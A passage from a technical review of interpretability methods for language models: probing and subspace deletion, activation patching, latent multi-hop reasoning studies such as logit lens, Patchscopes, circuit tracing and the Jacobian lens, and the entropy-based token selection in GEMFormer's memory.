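A probe could identify where phrases start with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more harm than deleting the same number of random directions, which suggests that BERT uses it. Elazar and colleagues concluded that grammatical relations matter too, but their evidence for this is weak. They deleted 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, which leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, its accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion. Across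 the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

The procedure removes only the information that a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues applied it to earlier layers, probes on later layers could often recover the property. Later layers can evidently rebuild it from information that a linear probe misses.

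Many researchers use a quicker version that deletes a single direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose a vector stores the same fact twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the fact from the second number. If the model reads the first number, its performance collapses even though the fact is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact.

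Both errors occurred in real networks. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of the accuracy, yet a new probe still read the depth perfectly. Another test used a pretrained Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer, that tracked whether a count was odd or even. Deleting one direction reduced its performance by 0.02%, while deleting every direction that a linear probe could use removed almost all of it. Jiang recommends training a new probe after each deletion to check that the information has gone. Jiang also found that a probe worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage.

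### Ablation and patching

Ablation overwrites the output of some part of the model, such as an attention head, with zeros or with its average over many texts. If performance drops, the part contributed something. But a head's output carries many kinds of information, and ablation removes them all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, usually prefer patching, which replaces the output with the same part's output from a run on a different prompt.

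For the nationality question, patching would go as follows:

1. Run the model on a copy of the text in which Derrickson is Canadian, and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the original text, but overwrite the vector at one position and layer with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer moves from "yes" towards "no".
4. Repeat for other positions, layers or heads.

The two texts differ only in nationality, so the patch changes nothing else. This also means that patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to that difference. A head that detects that the question is about nationality would do the same thing in both runs, so patching it would have no effect, even if the model needed that head to answer.

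Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a vector from the correct run into the altered one. This tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the answer, whereas copying from the altered run into the correct one tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the model has stored Derrickson's nationality at both "American" and "director" and can answer from either. Altering one has no effect because the other still supplies the fact, but restoring either one in the altered run brings the answer back. If the model instead needed two facts together, such as the nationalities of both men, altering either would spoil the answer, but restoring only one would not repair it.

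If editing one part of a model doesn't change its output, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that part. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over when a researcher disables another head. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### States that the model never meets

An edited vector may be unlike any that the model produces on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also examined three common kinds of intervention in practice, and all three moved vectors away from the natural distribution.

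This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But the edit may also activate a part of the network that normal text never activates. In a toy network by Grant and colleagues, one unit computes $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$. The network normally processes two vectors of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B vector. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that is normally inactive.

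*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion. A patch can appear to have located a property when it has combined one direction that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. *reward-lens* (2026), a tool for examining the models that score AI outputs during training, can catch some of these cases. It measures how far a patched vector lies from normal ones and flags those beyond a threshold. It classes a flagged edit as harmless if the edit barely changes the output. That is somewhat optimistic, since Grant and colleagues also show that an edit with no effect in one context can change the answer in another.

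### Fifteen models on a memory task

Gong combined attention weights, probes, patching, ablation and subspace removal in one study. The task was N-back, which psychologists use to measure working memory. The models were given sequences of 24 letters and had to classify each letter by whether it matched the one N places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "k, t, m, t" is a match, while the last letter of "t, k, m, t" is a lure, a near repeat that doesn't match because the earlier "t" is three places back. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures that were one place off, and to 4% of other non-matches.

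Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had pointed out that a model may do badly on N-back because it misunderstands the task. Gong tested for this by checking which rule best fitted each model's answers. A rule with the wrong N fitted best in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

The errors had two likely explanations. Gong and Zhang had suggested in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that attention itself was the limit, in which case attention should miss the target when the model errs. Alternatively, attention might find the target while the content of other letters interferes with the decision.

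To find which attention heads affected the answer, Gong patched one head at a time between two sequences that differed only in the target letter. At N = 2, the best single head recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference in the answer, depending on the model. When a model missed a true match, the top five heads favoured a neighbouring position over the target in a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of cases at N = 2, 3 and 4. In the other cases, the model missed the match even though these heads attended to the target.

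There are some exceptions to these medians. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may be less representative in those models.

In 91–96% of false alarms to lures, by contrast, a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, got more attention than the target. Gong attributes this to the heads searching for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure's position, although the pattern also seems to support the view that attention is the limit. On Gong's account, the model mistakenly accepts a match at the wrong distance. That would count as a failure to use information only if the model had registered the distance.

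The models' vectors held the difference between matches and lures in a simple form, but this information made little difference to their answers. At its best layer, a linear probe separated matches from lures almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3. The models' own preference for "match" over "no match" separated them with an AUC of only 0.63 and 0.58. At N = 2, the probe also correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that the model had labelled as matches.

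Gong then intervened to test the two explanations. The measure was sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. It is 0 at chance, and the models' median was 2.57 at N = 1 and 0.91 at N = 4. To remove interference, Gong averaged the vectors for each of the 20 letters, which gave a subspace of 19 directions that encode letter identity. The edit removed half of this content from every earlier letter except the target:

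$$h' = h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,UU^\top(h - \mu)$$

The columns of $U$ are the 19 directions, and $\mu$ is the average over all letters. The table compares this edit with the others. Its values are medians over models and over N from 2 to 4, except in the last row, which covers only N = 2 and 3.

| Edit | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Replace the top ten heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
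| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

Removing half of the distractors' letter content raised sensitivity (d′) in 42 of 43 cases, mainly by reducing false alarms. The models recognised true matches about as often as before. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, the removal raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, while sharpening attention raised it by 0.01. Interference therefore seems to be the main limit in that model too, despite where its top heads attended.

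Unfamiliar internal states are unlikely to explain this gain, since they would normally make a model worse, and the random subspace made little difference. They may have played some part when Gong removed all of the distractors' letter content, which helped less than removing half. Gong's mathematical account doesn't explain that difference. The edit isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target.

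Xiong, Li and colleagues had reached the interference explanation earlier the same year in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that models encode several remembered items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Suppressing information about the letters improved performance. When Gong repeated their edit, which removes a single direction, the median gain was 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from the larger subspace. Xiong and colleagues also showed that a two-layer transformer trained for the task can solve it perfectly, so the limit is not inherent to the transformer architecture.

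Gong studied only letters, in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the problem probably extends further. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on retrieving information among competing items, and accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference.

These results are stronger evidence for the complaint about blurring than any Burtsev and colleagues offered. A network can find the right item, hold the relevant information in readable form, and still make a mistake because of other content in the same vectors. A separate memory with only a few relevant words might reduce this interference. But stored words pass through attention layers too, so the "American" that describes the film *Ed Wood* could interfere with the one that describes the director.

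### Editing a token memory

A researcher has to edit something and run the model again to learn whether the model uses its stored tokens and whether those tokens are complete.

| Edit | Test it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a stored token, or replace it with a neutral word | Used (weak evidence) | The input may be unlike anything in training |
| Swap a stored token for another entity, such as "Canadian" for "American" | Used | The memory may now contradict the document |
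| Block attention to the slot | Used, and at which layers | The blocked attention weight moves to other positions |
| Keep the memory fixed and change the document | Complete | The memory may now contradict the document |

Deleting a stored word corresponds to ablation. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the document as a backup. The researcher should also delete a stored word unrelated to the question, as with Gong's random heads, to see how much harm any deletion does.

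A swap corresponds to patching. It works better on bridge questions than on yes-or-no questions, where a model disrupted by the swap will give the predicted answer about half the time. Suppose the question asks when the singer of Radiohead was born, and the memory holds "Thom Yorke". The researcher can replace that name with another person whose date of birth is in the document. A model that uses the memory should then give that person's date of birth, which it is unlikely to produce by chance.

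A researcher can block attention to a memory slot by setting its attention scores so low that the softmax gives it a weight of practically zero. The slot stays in place, so the positions of the other tokens don't shift. The block has to cover every layer and every position that could read the slot. Otherwise the content could move to another position in an early layer and reach the answer from there. Blocking a few layers at a time can show in which layers the model reads the memory. Researchers have made related edits to other designs, such as masking a memory that the model wrote itself or damaging vector slots.

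Where the model reads the document as well as the memory, a combination of edits can separate the two routes. For the nationality question, the researcher would make Derrickson American or Canadian in the memory, and independently in the document, while Wood stays American. That gives four runs. The two in which memory and document agree should produce "yes" and "no", and the other two are informative:

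| Memory | Document | Answer follows memory | Answer follows document | Either can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | American | No | Yes | No |
| American | Canadian | Yes | No | No |

If the answer follows the memory, the model used the stored word, and the document had no separate influence on this point. If the answer follows the document, the model did not use the stored word, even though it was readable and relevant. If "Canadian" in either place is enough to produce "no", the model used the memory, but the memory was an incomplete record of what influenced the answer.

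Token memory is easier to edit than vector memory. To change a nationality in a vector memory, a researcher first has to find the directions that encode it, which is difficult for the reasons Jiang and Grant and colleagues describe. In a token memory, the researcher replaces the word, and the slot then holds an ordinary embedding that the model has processed many times. The combination of the edited memory and the document may still be unfamiliar. GEMFormer copies its memory from the document, so the two never conflicted about Derrickson's nationality during training, and the model may respond to a contradiction differently from how it normally uses the memory.

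## Tracing multi-step reasoning inside an ordinary transformer

A transformer without a separate memory can still work through an intermediate step, and researchers can often find that step in its vectors. For example, a language model may complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". To reach that answer by reasoning, the model must first identify the performer as John Lennon, whose name is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity, and they call the reasoning latent because the model doesn't write it out. As in the Radiohead question, the second lookup depends on the first, but here the model has no document to read and must recall both facts from training.

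### Finding a name that nobody wrote

The model may also reach "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut, if it has learned to associate her name directly with "Imagine". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues that tests of latent reasoning should exclude such cases. One way to find them is to delete part of the prompt. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) excluded any question that a model still answered correctly when given only "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

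Many researchers look for the bridge entity itself with the logit lens. To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies the vector from its last layer by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. If "Stevie" scores highly at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the vector there probably encodes Stevie Wonder.

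Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used this lens on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. (They are not the group behind HotpotQA.) They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Their recall score for a bridge entity at layer *l* was

$$\text{recall}^{(l)} = \log\, \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{(l)})\,W_U\big)_{e}$$

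Here $x^{(l)}$ is the vector at the last token of the description, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and *e* is the first token of the entity's name. To test the first hop, they compared the scores for the original prompt and a changed one. Stevie Wonder's score should be higher for "Superstition" than for "Thriller", and higher for "the singer of" than for "a plagiarist of".

To test the second hop, they shifted the vector in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

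$$\hat{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \alpha\, \nabla_{x}\, \text{recall}^{(l)}$$

If the model uses the bridge entity, its completion of the two-hop prompt should then become more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that showed the expected effect at the best layer for each test, where chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, against a different song or other starting entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
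| First hop, against a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The test for the second hop is also weak, since it checks only whether a tiny increase in recall moves the output in the right direction, not how far.

In the smallest model, both hops succeeded together in at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated events with rates of 71% and 64% would coincide about 45% of the time, so the joint figure adds little to the separate ones. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by question type. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types showed both hops in more than 64% of prompts.

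### A second hop that comes too late

Biran and colleagues wanted to know where and in what order the two hops happen. They used a method called Patchscopes, which uses the model to generate descriptions of its own vectors. They saved the vector at "Imagine" and substituted it for the placeholder at the end of another prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model may then write "John Lennon" and a description of him. This can work in early layers, where the logit lens doesn't rank the name highly.

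They studied six Llama and Pythia models, comparing questions that each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| What Patchscopes found | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9 on average | 46%, layer 11.9 |
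| Final answer at the last word ("is") | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

The bridge entity appeared as often when the model failed as when it succeeded, but three layers later. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop then starts too late. The remaining layers may not contain the fact about Lennon's wife, even if earlier layers do.

To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue from there. This back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these percentages assume the best choice of layers for each question. They don't present back-patching as a practical remedy.

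Some details fit the explanation less well. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases, so a late first hop can't explain every failure. In Llama 3 70B, the answer first appeared at the last word at layer 30.7 on average, and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. Those averages cover different sets of prompts, but they suggest that the information passed from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt need not be a name that Patchscopes can decode.

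These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The studies matter here because they showed that a reasoning step the model doesn't write out can be located inside it, and that researchers can change the answer by editing the vector at that location.

### Supplying the missing entity

Back-patching gives the model another attempt with its own vector. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, had earlier supplied the bridge entity from outside. One of their prompts asked GPT-2 where the world's largest coral reef system is, and they added the phrase "The Great Barrier Reef" to the model's internal state. They marked the phrase's tokens with ones in a list as long as the vocabulary, turned the list into a vector with the unembedding matrix, and added it to the output of one attention layer:

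$$a^{(l)} \leftarrow a^{(l)} + \tau\, b\, W_U^{\top}$$

Here *b* is the list of zeros and ones, and *τ* sets the strength. On 106 hand-written prompts, with the best layer and strength, the probability of the right next token rose by an average of 45% in one size of GPT-2 and 68% in another. On 1,000 prompts generated from 2WikiMultiHopQA data, it rose by 424% and 204%.

The larger gains started from very low probabilities. On the generated prompts, the smaller model gave the right token an average probability of 0.00086 before injection, and five times that is still below 0.5%. For the larger model on the same prompts, injecting common words unrelated to the question also helped, by 17.6% in one comparison, so part of its gain did not depend on injecting the right entity. On the hand-written prompts, unrelated words lowered the probability, which is better evidence that the injected content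 mattered.

An injection resembles writing to a token memory because a person can read what goes in. However, it loses word order, and it tests whether the model can use the entity it is given, not whether the model had recalled it. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) extended the experiments to other GPT-style models and added Attention Lens, a tool that learns to translate each attention head's output into words.

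### Several candidates at once

A model may represent several possible bridge entities at once rather than just one. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) asked models for the first letter of the colour of a banana. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed "yellow" along with other colours such as "brown" and "green". The final scores for the colours' first letters followed much the same order as the middle-layer scores for the colours themselves.

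They tested this more widely on 6,547 questions that asked for a fact about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its calling code. For each of 14 question types, they fitted a linear model that predicted the scores of all possible answers from the middle-layer scores of 117 countries. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the final answer scores on average. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%.

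The pattern partly held for invented celebrities. Linear models fitted on real people still explained over 30% of the variation for fictitious ones, and 61% for calling codes. The network seems to run a similar second step whether or not it starts from a true fact.

Shalev and colleagues did not edit the candidates, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show direct causation. "Yellow" and "y" could each arise separately from "banana", though the matching order of several candidates makes that less likely. If the parallel routes are real, reading only the top candidate gives an incomplete account of the step, as would a token memory that stored only one candidate.

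### From Dallas to Austin

With the methods described so far, researchers look for an entity they already have in mind. Circuit tracing is meant to map a computation without assuming what the steps are. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

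They worked in stages:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks, whose units often respond to unrelated things, partly because of superposition. The replacement has 30 million features. Only a few are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They ran the prompt through this replacement model. It uses the original model's attention weights for that prompt, plus correction terms wherever its vectors differ from the original's.
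3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, then removed the weak links. They call the result an attribution graph.
4. They labelled features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the Texas features.

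The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

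The best evidence came from suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which shows that it used the state features to answer that prompt. Some other swaps worked only when the inserted features were activated more strongly, notably swaps that inserted a place that was not a US state.

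Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for the published examples, which are among the successes, they say the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. Part of the computation passes through correction terms that have no interpretation.

The treatment of attention is a bigger problem for questions about a document. The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what happened to information after a head moved it, but not why the head attended to that position. For the Derrickson and Wood question, the graph can't fully explain why the model took "American" from a sentence about the director and not from one about the film, because much of that choice depends on the attention weights that circuit tracing holds fixed.

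### Unspoken words in newer models

A more recent method is much cheaper to apply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same way as the last one, an assumption that works poorly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with one matrix per layer:

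$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The matrix records how a small change to a vector at a given layer and position affects the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The lens then lists the words that a vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

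For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each word has its own direction, so the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vector without changing the rest. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the middle entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new entity in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also checked whether the swap had inserted the answer along with the entity, which could happen if the direction for "ant" contained a little of "6". Swapping the answers directly took effect in later layers than swapping the middle entities, which suggests the entity swap worked through a separate, earlier step.

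Another experiment shows how a probe could identify an entity but miss the part of the vector that most affects the answer. The researchers built a vector for each middle entity without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can express in words and the remainder. The first part typically made up 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the part the lens can express.

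The swaps also failed often. In another test, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers in prompts that asked for a fact about them, such as the capital of France. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Most failures involved items that the lens had detected only weakly before the edit, especially numbers. The model may have processed these in a form that doesn't correspond to single words.

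### Facts that the text supplies

Almost all of these experiments concern facts that the model learned in training, while a token memory copies words from the input. A model's task is easier when the input contains both facts. Yang and colleagues note that models can name Stevie Wonder's mother if the prompt states who she is and who sang "Superstition". But an observer faces a new difficulty, because the text may mention several people and nationalities, and the model has to keep track of which nationality belongs to whom, which researchers call binding.

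A list of words doesn't show how the model has linked the concepts they name. Suppose a document describes Derrickson as American and Wood as British, and the lens shows "American", "British" and "director". An observer can't tell which man the model has linked with which country. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges this problem and suggests that models may impose a structure on these concepts that the lens can't detect. A token memory that stored only the words would have the same problem.

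How a model represents a fact may also depend on whom the text is discussing. According to the same paper, Bogdan and Lindsey found that models represent an entity's name or traits in one format while the text is about that entity, and in another if the entity appeared earlier. They call these formats "slots", though they are parts of ordinary representations, not separate places like memory slots. The models could use only the format for the current entity to answer direct questions about a fact. An observer might therefore find Derrickson's nationality in a vector after the text has moved on to Wood, but in a form that the model can't use to answer a question about it.

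The Anthropic researchers found a similar gap using passages in Spanish and other languages that never named the language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in both kinds of task, so the word was readable and relevant in both, but the model used it only for some of them.

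Conversely, the model can use information that does not appear in the lens. In eleven passages with fixed-width lines, the model usually broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, though they did when the researchers asked for the count.

The lens may also largely miss how a model finds an answer in a supplied text. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell almost to zero, but performance on SQuAD, which tests this kind of reading, hardly changed. The researchers kept the directions for any words the model was about to say, which may have protected some answers. Most SQuAD questions also need only one lookup, so multi-step HotpotQA questions could depend more on the lens directions.

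### The price of looking inside

None of these methods makes a vector readable in the sense used here, since each needs a decoding tool. They also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for Claude. The work for each prompt varies a great deal:

| Method | Preparation | Work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues used it | A prompt for decoding vectors | About 3,000 generated texts for one position in a 32-layer model |
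| Circuit tracing | A replacement model with 30 million features | One to two hours for a trained person, plus time for interventions |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, from 1,000 prompts | One matrix multiplication per layer at each position, plus another run for each swap |

The figure for Patchscopes comes from trying every pair of layers three times, and a user interested in a particular layer could run far fewer trials. The Jacobian lens outputs a short list of words, which makes it nearly as readable in practice as token memory. However, it has no single entry for a concept that takes more than one token, such as "prompt injection", and some of its readouts make no sense to people.

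The results on relevance are good for simple questions with a known bridge entity. Picking out the right intermediate step is harder for an observer who doesn't already know it, because the top words in a readout may also include the topic, the task or the coming answer. Circuit tracing helps more here because it connects features to one another, but an expert must then label and group them.

These methods are best supported as a way to show that the model uses an intermediate entity. The test is to swap that entity for another and see whether the model gives the answer the new one implies. A token memory would have to pass the same kind of test, and the Anthropic researchers report how often the swap works. But a successful swap doesn't show that each readout is a reliable record of how the model reached a particular answer, because a shortcut can also contribute to the original answer,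 as it did in the Dallas prompt.

None of these methods can yet give a complete account of a model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens paper does not claim that monitoring the lens's output would be enough to catch a model with harmful plans. One reason is that training might reinforce a behaviour until it runs automatically, as line-breaking does, without appearing among the words the lens can read.

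## How input tokens are selected for a separate memory

GEMFormer's memory holds ordinary words, so an observer can read it without special tools. What the observer can learn from those words about the answer depends partly on how they were chosen. GEMFormer uses a transformer to choose them, the same kind of network whose reasoning the memory is supposed to make easier to inspect.

### GEMFormer step by step

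The transformer is RoBERTa, which is BERT trained for longer and on more text, as Liu, Ott and colleagues described in *RoBERTa* (2019). GEMFormer uses the basic size, with 125 million parameters. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, which is usually too few for the ten paragraphs of a HotpotQA question. Sagirova and Burtsev therefore process the document in pieces:

1. Split the document into segments that fit into RoBERTa's input together with the question. Neighbouring segments overlap by 20 tokens, to avoid cutting an answer in half.
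2. Run the question and each segment through RoBERTa's layers (the encoder). A language-modelling head then turns the last vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Compute the entropy of the probabilities at each position. Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability.
4. Drop punctuation, special markers and stop words, which are very common words such as "the".
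5. Copy the remaining tokens whose entropy is below a threshold into the memory, up to 200 of them.
6. Put the question and the memory in front of every segment and run RoBERTa again. Small output networks predict the answer and the supporting facts.
7. Compare the predictions from all segments and take the most probable answer.

The encoder learns to answer questions during training, while the language-modelling head keeps its original weights. Before each epoch (a pass through the training data), the latest version of the encoder selects a new set of memories, according to DeepPavlov's blog post *Memory enhances ChatGPT performance in multi-hop QA*. In its example, a two-paragraph document becomes a memory of fifteen words, ending in "born, July, 1935, Canadian, actor". The memory omits the words' positions in the document. Storing them would take little space and would let an observer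 tell whether "American" came from the sentence about Ed Wood or the one about the film.

RoBERTa processes the segments separately, so a fact in one segment can affect the prediction from another only through the memory. If Derrickson and Wood are in different segments, the model needs the memory to compare their nationalities. This should help an observer, because any reasoning across segments has to go through words that a person can read. However, a version without memory, which also processes the segments separately, scores only 1.6 points lower on HotpotQA. The model can evidently answer most of the questions it gets right without the memory, either because both paragraphs are in the same segment or because it takes a shortcut.

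The model also selects tokens in one step and scores each segment separately. In the Radiohead example, it scores the segment with Thom Yorke's birth date together with a question that doesn't mention him. Unless that segment also says that he is the band's singer, the model has no basis for scoring the date as relevant.

### A worked example, and a problem with the formula

The standard definition of entropy, for a vocabulary of *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, is

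$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j$$

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "American", "Canadian", "British" and "French". At one position the model gives "American" a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. At another it gives "American" 70% and each of the others 10%. The table shows the entropy at each position, calculated with natural logarithms, and two rescaled versions of it.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Divided by *n* | Divided by log *n* |
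|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.121 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.940 | 0.235 | 0.678 |

Sagirova and Burtsev used a threshold of 0.3 for HotpotQA. At that threshold, the standard definition keeps the first token and rejects the second. Under their printed formula, which divides the sum by *n*, both tokens would pass.

The printed formula can't be right for a vocabulary as large as RoBERTa's. With about 50,000 tokens, the standard entropy is at most log 50,000, or 10.8, and dividing by 50,000 leaves at most about 0.0002. Every token would then fall far below the threshold. But the entropies reported for HotpotQA range from 0.017 to 0.625 in an average document, with a mean of 0.460.

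These values would fit either the standard definition or division by log *n*, which puts entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. The second seems more likely. Under the standard definition, a position where two words are equally probable has an entropy of 0.69, and a typical ten-paragraph document would be expected to have at least one position that uncertain. If the values were divided by log *n*, a threshold of 0.3 still admits positions where the model is as uncertain as in a choice among 26 equally likely tokens. For reusing the thresholds, the released code is a more reliable source for the scaling than the printed formula.

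### What the entropy measures

Sagirova and Burtsev interpret entropy as a measure of how easily the model can predict a token from the question and the surrounding text. They expect relevant tokens to be easier to predict. Measuring this would normally require hiding the token first, but they don't describe doing so. In the method they describe, "American" is still in RoBERTa's input when the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at that position.

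The usual way to score a text with a masked language model is to mask each token in turn, as Kauf and Ivanova explain in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (2023). This requires a separate run for every token (*Dual-objective Language Models*, 2025), so a document of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 runs instead of a handful. The scores can also be misleading for names. Kauf and Ivanova found that words outside the vocabulary, which the model splits into several tokens, get inflated scores when only one piece is masked. They recommend masking the later pieces of the word as well.

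RoBERTa can largely reproduce a token when it is visible, and its training included some practice at this. Liu and colleagues describe the training procedure, taken from BERT, which picks 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. Of these, 80% are masked, 10% are swapped for random tokens and 10% are left unchanged. The model therefore learns to repeat a visible token if it suits the context and to correct it if it doesn't. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that a model trained this way partly loses a token's identity in its lower layers and recovers it in the top ones. Low entropy at a visible token may show little more than that the model has recovered the token's identity.

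Sagirova and Burtsev's heatmaps of entropy in the Derrickson and Wood document show that, before fine-tuning, RoBERTa had low entropy at nearly every token except the new markers they had added for titles and sentences. After one epoch of training on questions, entropy had risen in most of the document, while some tokens in the supporting sentences had kept their earlier values. In this example, the encoder mainly became less certain about the rest of the document, although Sagirova and Burtsev write that it becomes more certain about the evidence.

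A simpler explanation is that the encoder has changed while its old head stayed frozen. The question-answering task does not train the encoder to keep producing vectors that this head can decode, so entropy rises wherever the vectors change too much. The tokens that reach the memory would then be those whose vectors the head can still decode. This fits what happened when Sagirova and Burtsev trained the head together with the encoder, which lets the head adapt to the encoder's changes. Entropy no longer differed much between the evidence and the rest of the text, and the memory brought no gain. They instead suggest that training a head to predict every token does not teach it to favour the evidence.

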